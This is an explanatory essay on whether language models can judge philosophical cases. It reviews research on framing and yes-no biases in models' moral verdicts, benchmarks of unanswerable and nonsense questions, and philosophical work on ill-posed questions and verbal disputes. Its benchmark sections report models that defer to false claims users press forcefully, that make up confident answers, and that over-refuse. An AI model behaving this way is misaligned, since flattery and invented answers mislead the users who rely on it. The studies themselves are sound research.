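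In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman looked for signs of expertise by giving moral cases in varying orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. People who first considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley were more likely to treat diverting the trolley as equally bad. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It even affected whether philosophers later endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

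In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order and framing, and the judgments of philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues involved were no more stable than those of the others.

These results are about moral dilemmas people find difficult, so they don't imply that philosophers waver over whether torture for fun is wrong. Philosophers may also be better at other things, such as noticing what follows from a verdict. But philosophers who use reflective equilibrium may start from different commitments because they read the same cases in different orders.

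### What a model's verdict might be evidence of

Suppose a language model's answer is that Bob only believes, rather than knows, that Jill drives an American car. The answer might summarise what people have written, reflect the ratings that developers used to train the model further, or express the model's own judgement. It might also provide no evidence about Bob. More than one of these explanations can be partly true, and different observations would support each one.

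*Can Machines Philosophize? (2025)* supports the view that models' verdicts summarise human testimony, by describing their outputs as reflecting the distribution of views in their training text. A good summary would still be useful, like a cheap opinion poll. If models' verdicts are such summaries, they should match people's verdicts, including on new cases, and be split where people are split. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology (2025)*, four models gave moral ratings much like those of humans on 30 existing scenarios, but the match got worse after small changes of wording that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, which was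 fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Newer models may do better.

Researchers can compare a model before and after later training on ratings to find out whether that training produced a verdict. If the verdict appears only afterwards, it reflects what the raters or the company preferred, but it may still be right. Joshua Greene tried to discredit some human intuitions in a similar way, using brain scans that linked them to emotion. His critic Selim Berker replied that the argument still needs an intuition about which features of a case matter morally. Similarly, training that makes a model reluctant to recommend killing might have improved or worsened its moral judgement, and we can't tell which just from knowing where the reluctance came from.

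A model that judges independently should pass tests like the altered trolley problem, even when the cases are unlike any in its training text. It would be more impressive if the model rejected the usual verdict for a reason that people then accepted. A model that has read discussions of Gettier cases may only be repeating their verdict, so researchers could also remove every such discussion from the training text and see whether the model still denied that Bob knows. People who have never studied philosophy tend to deny it, which suggests that the human verdict doesn't come only from textbooks.

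Finally, a verdict that changes when only the answer labels change is not evidence about the case. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements did not stand.

### Saying no and doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. They looked for omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action worse than an equally harmful failure to act, and yes-no bias, a preference for one of the two words regardless of the question.

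In the first study described in Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more strongly than people did. For the group problems, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

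The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas as logically equivalent questions, and most of the models leaned towards "no". The third used everyday problems from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Changing the question from whether it was wrong to act to whether it was wrong not to act produced a gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?"

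In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur. This is good evidence that chatbot fine-tuning produced the biases in that model, even though it was meant to improve the model's behaviour.

The omission result needs more support. *OMIT the Action (2026)* objects that the result depends on only 13 pairs of stories and a few model families, and that all the stories concern one conflict, between following moral rules and producing the best outcome.

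### Newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A person who answers "no" to "Do you approve of this?" may disapprove, prefer the word "no", or prefer whichever answer comes last on the page. Huang asked each question in many equivalent forms to separate these possibilities.

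The basic calculation is simple. Take a dilemma in which breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the model favours breaking the rule when it has to say "yes" to do so, and let *q* be the probability when it has to say "no". Then

Stance = *p* + *q* − 1

Bias = *p* − *q*

For instance, a model with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9 has a stance of 0.4, so it leans towards breaking the rule. It also has a bias of −0.4, because it favours whichever answer means saying "no". Both measures range from −1 to 1, and a consistent model would have a bias of 0.

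Averaged over the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, close to the maximum. Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word "no" and the other −0.21 to the order of the answers. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a bias of 0.42. Other recent models leaned towards "yes", so the 2025 finding that models prefer "no" does not hold for all models.

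More reasoning usually reduced the largest biases. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases, though Huang warns that its answers were so decisive that the test could easily have missed a tendency to be swayed. Every model had at least one measurable bias in some form of the test.

But Huang also found that the models' judgments about the dilemmas were fairly consistent, which a forced "yes" or "no" could hide. He asked the models to rate each course of action on a scale, and separately to state a decision in their own words. Other models then read the free answers and recorded the decision in each. Two of these judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions matched the ratings closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

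The biases were largest when a model's ratings were close to undecided, and they almost vanished when it had a clear preference. This is inconvenient for philosophers, who are most likely to want another opinion on the cases that divide people. The training data for Huang's models may also have included these dilemmas, so a stable view could still be a summary of what people have said. Because he kept the stories the same throughout, his results don't show whether newer models still have a stronger omission bias than humans.

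Irrelevant material can also change verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages about unrelated events, such as noticing a foul smell, before moral questions. In the worst case, unpleasant passages made a small Llama model over 30% less likely to choose the right action when the choice was clear, for example between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The effects on GPT-4.1 were much weaker and often not statistically significant. Shaw and colleagues compare this with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. But Knobe's review suggests that such manipulations affect people's intuitions less than early studies implied, so the comparison may make the models look better than they are.

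### A thousand copies of one opinion

If model verdicts summarised human opinion, they should preserve human disagreement. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeatedly asked four older OpenAI models about the trolley problem. The table gives the percentage of yes answers to three prompts. The first prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The second also described the situation. The third named the problem but asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

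| Model | Named | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o said yes in 14% of its answers, but in most of the others it refused or didn't commit itself rather than saying no, probably because the question sounded like a request for advice about killing someone. The 14% figure was also unstable, since the same version of the model had said yes 30% of the time nine days earlier. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is suspicious too, because the model kept saying "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

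All four models almost always chose to pull the lever when the question was asked in the clearer ways. Most people would also pull it, but a real minority would not, and someone who polled only these models would hardly notice that minority. The models differed more on the footbridge case. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o3-mini did so in 71% of its answers when the prompt described the situation.

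Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who thought about a case separately. Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time, and we thought the two possible answers equally likely before hearing her. Her testimony makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of her answer. If a second witness of the same quality independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, but if he only copied her, they stay at 4 to 1. Agreement between two models trained on much the same text falls somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows exactly where. Huang found that most of his models ranked the dilemmas similarly, which could be because they all responded to the features that matter or because their training texts overlapped.

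### Pain

Some philosophers might accept a model's verdict on whether Bob knows something but not its verdict on whether pain is bad, because they think one has to feel pain to see what is bad about it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog takes this worry seriously but replies that models learn from human writing, so they will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if judging such questions does require consciousness, people could build conscious AI systems to do it.

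The first reply shows that a model can give the right answer without having felt anything. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can likewise learn from others that it is bad, just as someone who is colour-blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red. But a person who relies on testimony may not know what to think about a case the testimony doesn't settle. Suppose a doctor has to choose between a treatment that causes ten minutes of agony and one that causes a dull ache for a year. Patients disagree about such choices, and a model that had only learned their opinions would have no experience of its own to draw on. It might still reason well from their reports, perhaps better than a healthy doctor who has never suffered either kind of pain.

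Building conscious systems would avoid the dependence on testimony but create other problems. A model that learned from human text would describe pain vividly whether or not it felt any, so we couldn't use its reports to tell whether we had succeeded. Anything it did feel might not resemble human pain closely enough to help. And if the system had to suffer to judge suffering, its makers would be causing the harm they wanted to understand.

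It is also unclear whether experience is enough. Some people with brain injuries say that they feel pain but don't mind it. They have the sensation but apparently lack whatever makes it seem bad to the rest of us. Perhaps minding something, or wanting it to stop, is what matters. If so, a being could learn a good deal about why pain is bad from wanting other things to stop. But establishing whether an AI system wants anything in that sense is about as hard as establishing whether it feels pain.

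## Ill-posed questions and how they are dissolved

An ill-posed question has no correct answer as asked, because it has a false presupposition, lacks a clear meaning or leaves the answer undetermined. A request for a person or a model to give a verdict on a case is sometimes ill-posed, because it assumes a right verdict where there is none. Dissolving a question means showing that it is ill-posed and explaining why it seemed to need an answer.

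### Hadamard's conditions

Mathematicians have an exact version of this idea. In the early twentieth century Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician, gave three conditions for a well-posed problem:

1. A solution exists.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution varies continuously with the data, so a small enough error in the data makes only a small difference to the solution.

"Which real number has the square −1?" fails the first condition, and "Which number has the square 4?" fails the second, because 2 and −2 both do. Calculating a car's speed at each moment from a record of its position can fail the third. If the record contains a rapid wobble, such as 0.01 × sin(10,000*t*), the position is never off by more than 0.01, but the calculated speed can be off by 100. A smaller but faster wobble can make the error in the speed even larger.

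The first condition has a clear counterpart in philosophy, since many suspect questions have no true answer. The second does too, though a question with several correct answers usually just needs rewording. The troublesome cases are those where the facts are compatible with several rival answers and nothing favors one over the others.

The third condition doesn't carry over well, because instability is a reason to distrust an answer but not to reject the question. People's verdicts on moral dilemmas change with the order in which the cases are presented, but that is a fault in the people rather than in the dilemmas. A good question can also have an answer that depends on a tiny detail, as when a single vote decides an election.

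### Four kinds of defect

In 1950 Peter Strawson discussed the sentence "The king of France is wise." France has no king, so Strawson thought the question of whether he is wise doesn't arise. Bertrand Russell had analysed the sentence as partly claiming that France has a king, which makes it false, so on his theory the answer is no. They therefore disagree about whether the question is ill-posed, though both would tell the questioner that France has no king. Philosophical questions can have false presuppositions too. René Descartes asked where in the brain the soul acts on the body and chose the pineal gland, but if there are no souls, any location he chose would have been wrong.

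Gilbert Ryle described a different defect, the category mistake, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the University is. As *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) explains, he has treated the University as another thing of the same type, when it is the way those things are organised. Ryle thought that people who ask how the mind pushes the body around make the same mistake. But odd questions aren't always defective. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes sentences that a suitable context can make meaningful from pure nonsense like "settling dog transparent". For example, "How heavy was Tuesday?" sounds like a category mistake, but it makes sense if one postman is asking another how heavy his bag was that day.

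A question may also have no fixed sense. In 1932 Rudolf Carnap imagined someone who invents the word "teavy" and claims that some things are teavy and others aren't, but can't say how to tell which are which. "Is this stone teavy?" looks like a question, but nobody has given it a meaning. Carnap thought metaphysicians' talk of "the Absolute" was meaningless in the same way.

The last defect is an undetermined answer, which the philosopher Derek Parfit studied in his work on personal identity. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened and still be unable to say whether it is the same club. Parfit called such questions empty because the possible answers only describe the same facts differently.

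He argued that questions about people can be empty as well. In a case he took from David Wiggins, surgeons transplant one half of Nora's brain into each of two brainless bodies. Each of the two people who wake up remembers Nora's life, has her character and believes that she is Nora. What has happened to Nora?

- She can't be both of them. As Parfit (1995) puts it in an interview, they are two different people, so it can't be true that each of them is her.
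- She could be just one of them, but nothing favours the left half over the right.
- She could have died. But people have survived the loss of half their brain, so if only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that Nora was still alive. It would be strange if a second success killed her.

The case has some basis in real experiments. Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, describes studies of patients after surgeons had disconnected the two halves of their brains. Psychologists could show each half a different written question and get a different answer from each hand.

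Parfit (1993) says that we can ask what would happen to a person who divides, but that the question would have no answer. Many people find this hard to accept, and Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, suggests that this is because most of us are inclined to believe that our identity must be determinate in every conceivable case. Other philosophers do give an answer. David Lewis held that two people had shared Nora's body all along. That avoids the puzzle, but it means that the number of people in a room today can depend on an operation next year.

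A question can be impossible to answer without having any of these defects. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, and nobody will ever know which. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that consciousness may be a similar case, with an ordinary natural explanation that human minds can't grasp, just as a rat can't grasp arithmetic. If he is right, the question of how brains produce consciousness is well-posed, but we can't answer it. So centuries of failure to answer a question don't show that it is defective, and anyone who claims it is must identify the defect.

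### Carnap's frameworks

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap offers a general way of dealing with questions about what exists. He says that to talk about a new kind of thing, people must first adopt a linguistic framework, a set of expressions and rules for using them. They can then ask questions within that framework, which he calls internal questions. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question about numbers, and the rules of arithmetic settle it, since 101 is prime. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is an internal question about things, which someone can settle by looking.

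"Are there numbers?" also has an internal reading, on which the answer is trivial. Five is a number, so there are numbers. Philosophers who argue about whether numbers exist say they mean a different question, one that comes before accepting the framework. Carnap replies that they have never explained this question in terms that would let anyone answer it. He can't think of any evidence that both a believer in numbers and a sceptic would accept as relevant. He therefore calls it a pseudo-question and suggests that the real issue is the practical one of whether to use the language of numbers.

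One choice can be better than another. Physicists could try to use only rational numbers, which are ratios of whole numbers, since every measurement yields one, but they would lose ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, an irrational number. Carnap says that if a ball really had left a sealed box at a séance, as some spiritualists claimed, it might be sensible to adopt a framework with four dimensions of space.

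W. V. Quine objected that there is no sharp line between adopting rules of language and accepting claims about the world, for the same reasons he rejected analytic truth. If he is right, deciding to talk about numbers is itself a kind of belief in them. Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Even so, Carnap's method works better for numbers than for questions that aren't about choosing a way of talking, such as a prisoner's question about whether the guards feel anything when they hurt him.

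### Wittgenstein's therapy

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the philosopher's treatment of a question to the treatment of an illness. In his later work he traced philosophical problems to misleading analogies in language and tried to remove these problems by reminding people how they ordinarily use the words.

One of Wittgenstein's examples was St Augustine's puzzle about measuring time. The past has gone, the future hasn't come and the present has no length, so there seems to be nothing to measure. Wittgenstein thought Augustine was picturing the measurement of a length, where the whole object lies beside the ruler. But people who boil an egg for four minutes can time it by starting a clock, waiting and reading it, without all four minutes being present at once. Once we see that "measure" works differently in the two cases, we have no reason to look for a stretch of time that is present as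 a whole.

Wittgenstein wanted such problems to disappear completely, and here Augustine's does. But a person can stop worrying about a question for bad reasons, such as boredom or trust in a confident teacher. If philosophical therapy succeeded whenever the person felt better, distracting them would count as success. The reminders about ordinary use must therefore be accurate and address the step that caused the trouble.

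### Explaining why people ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sets a stricter standard in *Dissolving the Question* (2008). He argues that one has to explain how a mind produces the feeling that a question needs an answer, because people may still have that feeling after the question is proved meaningless.

Yudkowsky's example is whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, yet still want to know whether there was *really* a sound. He pictures a network in which a central unit for "sound" connects to units for the features that usually go with it. The connections save effort because the mind can guess one feature from another. But when some features are present without the others, the mind can settle every feature and still leave the central unit unsettled, which feels like an unanswered question.

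Yudkowsky distinguishes an explanation of how a confusion arises from a story about why it was useful. The claim that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had more children, even if true, does not explain how the belief arises. He leaves free will to his readers as an exercise. One possible answer starts from a chess program, which lists the legal moves before it has worked out which is best, although its code already determines its choice. A person who planned this way would treat several actions as open until she chose one, and it would seem to her that any of them could happen, even if determinism were true. This explains the feeling well, but it does not settle whether she deserves punishment for what she does.

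The philosopher David Chalmers applies a similar idea to consciousness. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. Chalmers's (2018) meta-problem is, roughly, to explain why people say that there is a hard problem. Saying so is behaviour, so scientists could presumably explain it in terms of the brain. Illusionists think that consciousness as philosophers describe it is an illusion. They argue that if scientists can fully explain our belief in consciousness without mentioning consciousness, the belief could be true only by a lucky coincidence.

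White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, objects that each of the main positions on the hard problem can give its own account of what people say about it, with no way to decide which account is right. For instance, someone who thinks experience is a brain process can say that this process causes the reports, so an explanation in terms of the brain mentions experience after all. The hard problem also differs from the problem of free will. Options can feel open when they aren't, but it is much harder to see how someone could merely seem to have experiences, since seeming is apparently already an experience.

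### What a dissolution has to show

We can explain how people come to believe that there are trees, but this gives us no reason to doubt that there are any, because trees are part of the explanation. An explanation of a belief counts against it only if people would have had the belief whether or not it was true. A successful dissolution should therefore meet several requirements:

1. It identifies a specific defect, preferably one that the people who asked the question can recognise.
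2. It deals with nearby questions. If a repaired version captures what people wanted to know, someone still has to answer it.
3. It explains why the question seemed to need an answer, without assuming that it had one.
4. It doesn't also get rid of questions that are plainly fine.

Albert Einstein's treatment of simultaneity meets all four. Asking whether two distant explosions happened at the same time presupposes that the answer doesn't depend on how the observer is moving, and in 1905 Einstein showed how to do physics without this assumption. The repaired question, whether the explosions were simultaneous relative to the Earth, has an answer. People didn't notice the defect because the differences between observers are tiny at everyday speeds. Einstein didn't abolish questions about time in general, since a cause still comes before its effect for every observer.

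Parfit's treatment of division does fairly well. It identifies a defect and explains why we miss it, but Nora will still want to know whether to fear the operation as much as death. Parfit answers this separately, arguing that her relation to each of the two people contains what matters in survival, even if neither of them is Nora. Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit's argument for this seemed to rely on the claim that her identity is undetermined. Someone who accepts that claim can still reasonably dread the operation until she hears a good argument about what matters.

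### Dismissing good questions

The logical positivists, including Carnap, used the verification criterion as a general test for meaning. Under this criterion, a statement is meaningful only if observation could count for or against it, or if logic and the meanings of its words settle whether it is true. But the criterion is meaningless by its own standard, because no observation counts for or against it and it doesn't follow from what "meaningful" ordinarily means.

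Defenders of the verification criterion can present it as a proposal for how to use the word "meaningful". This avoids the contradiction, but a metaphysician doesn't have to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether Carnap's later distinction has the same weakness. Barry Stroud read Carnap as applying the criterion to scepticism about the external world, but *Stroud's Carnap* (2002) argues that he misrepresented both Carnap's aim and his method. If Carnap didn't need the criterion, its failure doesn't count against his use of frameworks.

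People have also given up too early on questions in science. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years, astronomers were identifying elements in stars from their light. Hadamard thought problems that fail his third condition had no physical meaning, but a CT scanner solves one whenever it reconstructs the inside of a body from X-rays. Engineers make the problem manageable by adding assumptions, such as that the image isn't wildly irregular. Philosophers may be able to rescue some of their questions the same way, as long as they state the assumptions they add.

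The skill of dissolving questions is easy to fake. A system that replied "that depends on what you mean" to everything would never accept a defective question, but it would be useless because it would never answer a sound one either. A test of whether a model notices defects therefore needs sound questions as well as defective ones.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

The largest test so far, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave 20 language models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 classed as unanswerable. These included questions with false premises, questions with no known answer and questions that left out necessary information. For instance, one user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A model passed if it avoided giving a definite answer, perhaps by asking for the weight.

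Results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models before and after training to reason at length. After that training, the models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite, confident answers.

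Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define one defect, the missing premise, in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from premises P, and let P′ be P with one premise removed. The problem (P′, Q) has a missing premise if F(P, Q) has exactly one member but F(P′, Q) doesn't. This definition covers failures of existence and uniqueness, Hadamard's first two conditions.

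They made 990 defective problems in several ways. Some were formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" Others paired a story with the wrong question, so one about Paco's cookies ended with "How many pencils does she have?" They also removed a number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. The table gives results for those 582 problems and for the intact originals. Length is measured in tokens, and the last three models are reasoning models.

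| Model | Noticed the missing premise | Length, defective | Length, intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The reasoning models wrote far more when a premise was missing, but only o1 did well at pointing out the gap. Many identified it early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. In Joe Carlsmith's terms, this looks more like a problem of disposition than of capability.

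### False premises and nonsense

Reasoning helps somewhat when a question's defect is a false claim about the world. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%, but models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the requests were strongest. Reasoning may have helped here because a model can reject a false claim and still give a definite answer, whereas it cannot work out a missing fact, such as the dog's weight, by thinking longer.

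Nonsense questions are a closer match for category mistakes. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2, as described by Arena, has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. An invented example in the same style is "What tensile strength should we aim for in our tax return?" Three AI judges decide whether a model clearly rejects each question, raises doubts but goes along with it, or answers as if it made sense.

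Clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while the best OpenAI and Google models reached 48%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Since models of similar size differ so much, Arena concludes that developers can train this ability.

The scores call for some caution, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, though the other two came from OpenAI and Google. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the benchmark confuses detecting nonsense with a style of response, because it heavily rewards outright refusal. A model that points out the problem and then tries to guess what the user needs gets less credit, although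 a good teacher might respond that way.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used both sound questions and questions with false premises to test a small model that runs on the user's device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of the 110 questions with false premises and wrongly refused only 0.7% of the 150 sound ones, so it was far too willing to answer. Models can also fail in the opposite way. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions badly makes models worse at ordinary questions.

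Newer tests still find many failures. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that involved things that don't exist. Eleven of the requests fooled every model and ten fooled none. Plausible names for nonexistent software packages were the most effective at fooling models, which suggests that models detect a defect more easily when the question also sounds wrong.

### How close are these to philosophical defects?

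The researchers usually knew that a question was defective because they had made it defective, for example by deleting a number. Philosophers have no such ground truth, and they often disagree about whether a question is defective. Ill-posed questions of the researchers' kind can also be repaired by supplying the missing number. *Personal Identity*, Parfit's 1971 article, concerns cases in which we know the answer to every other question and still don't know what to say about identity, so asking for more details about Nora's operation wouldn't help a model resolve the question.

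AbstentionBench has a category for questions that stay unanswerable however much information the user adds. But it defines them as questions without a commonly agreed answer, so the category covers both Nora's case and questions that are merely hard. Its sources also include moral dilemmas, and it counts a question as subjective when the correct answer depends on a personal viewpoint. Whether the answer to any moral question depends on a personal viewpoint is a philosophical issue. A model that gave an excellent argument for one side could score lower than a model that declined to take a view.

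These tests are still relevant, because a system that doesn't notice Paco's missing pencils can hardly be trusted to notice an empty question about identity. But passing them is weak evidence of philosophical competence. A better test would use pairs of philosophical cases that look alike, such as one where both of Nora's transplants succeed and another where only one does. A competent system should see that the argument for an undetermined answer applies only to the first case. It should also be able to explain how a critic like Lewis would reply.

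Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clear up confusions in language instead of building theories. Some people think that if he was right, language models are already near the best human level at philosophy. Models are good at criticising and clarifying prose, people use them for this every day, and companies have strong reasons to keep improving them. Such a system could help people one at a time without solving any grand problem.

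This is partly right, since a student stuck on Augustine's puzzle can probably get a clear explanation of Wittgenstein's reply from a current model. But that reply is already in the literature. An editor can also make a paragraph clearer without seeing that the question behind it rests on a bad analogy. The tests suggest that models are unreliable at noticing even simple defects, and none of these tests compares models with the best human philosophers.

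A philosophical therapist also has to resist pressure from the patient. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models often treat agreement as what the user wants, and in their experiment models let false claims pass more often when users asserted them more forcefully. Someone deeply attached to a confused question is likely to press it hard. A model that goes along with her, or soothes her without finding the mistake, might satisfy her as much as Wittgenstein would have, so her satisfaction can't be used to measure the model's skill.

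## Verbal disputes and how to detect them

A sound question can start a pointless argument when people use one of its words differently. The American philosopher William James gave the best-known example in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves too, so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel?

James said that this depends on what "go round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means passing from the squirrel's front to its right, back and left, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once people make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

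This is a verbal dispute, a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. It is also *merely* verbal, since nothing important depends on the word. Chalmers points out in *Verbal Disputes* that words sometimes do matter, since whether an interrogation counts as "torture" can greatly change how people respond to it. He also observes that the sentence in dispute does not by itself make the dispute verbal. Two people who agree that the man circled an animal can have a real dispute about whether he went round a squirrel, if one of them thinks the animal was a mouse.

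### Three accounts

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. If the dispute arises only partly for that reason, it is partly verbal.

According to C. S. I. Jenkins's *Merely Verbal Disputes* (2014), a sincere dispute is merely verbal when the parties don't disagree about its subject and only seem to because they use some piece of language differently. Knoll reports wide agreement on roughly these conditions and gives the word "billion" as an example. An American and an elderly Englishman may agree that a company is worth £5,000 million but seem to disagree about whether it is worth more than a billion, because the American means a thousand million and the Englishman means a million million.

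Eli Hirsch's test for verbal disputes uses imaginary communities. *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (Hirsch 2005) gives the example of a woman who insists that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If everyone in a community talked as she does, the sensible interpretation would be that "cup" in their language covers glasses, so what they say is true. People who deny that a glass is a cup also speak truly in ordinary English, so the dispute is verbal. Hirsch relies here on the principle of charity, by which interpreters should read people's statements as true, or at least reasonable, as far as they can.

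The principle of charity doesn't make every dispute verbal. Hirsch imagines a friend who thinks that a ball thrown into the air lands much faster than it left the hand. The friend and a community of people like him would all take this back after seeing a few experiments, so they are ignorant of physics rather than speaking another language.

The accounts can classify the same dispute differently. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. One person says she didn't lie. Another says she did, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, though he would change his mind if he thought harder about the word. Chalmers counts this dispute as verbal because they agree about what Sue did. He argues that Hirsch's test makes it a real dispute, since a community of people like the second man would be mistaken about their own word. Jenkins's account probably gives the same result as Chalmers's,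 because the dispute is about Sue's behaviour and they agree about that.

Chalmers's definition also has a weakness. The people watching the squirrel may never have thought about what "go round" means, so their disagreement about the man may explain their difference over the word, rather than the reverse. Chalmers doesn't claim to settle this, and falls back on a rough test of whether reasonable people would agree about the squirrel if they agreed about the word. Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, argues that "verbal dispute" covers both talking past each other and not really disagreeing, which would make some of the argument over how to define the term verbal too.

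### Banning the word

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so comparing definitions is an unreliable way to detect a verbal dispute. Chalmers recommends a "method of elimination" that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the suspect word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without them that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity bears on the original dispute. Roughly, if they agreed about the new sentence either way, they should also agree about the old one.
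3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If the new dispute might be verbal too, ban the suspect word in it and repeat.
4. If there is no such sentence, the original dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose two jurors disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute is real. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else in the sky. They might still disagree about whether to respect tradition, but that would affect their views on Pluto only by changing how they use "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count it as part of their dispute about Pluto.

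For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with two new terms, X₁ and X₂, one for each side's answer. Suppose a man reads a thermometer, not knowing that it is broken, and believes that it is 20 degrees outside. One epistemologist says that his belief is justified because his evidence supports it. Another says that it isn't, because a broken thermometer doesn't reliably lead to the truth. Call evidential support justification₁ and reliability justification₂. Both can agree that the belief has justification₁ but not justification₂, that the man has done nothing foolish, and that he shouldn't rely on the thermometer once he learns that it is broken. If they agree on all such points, they have no reason to go on arguing.

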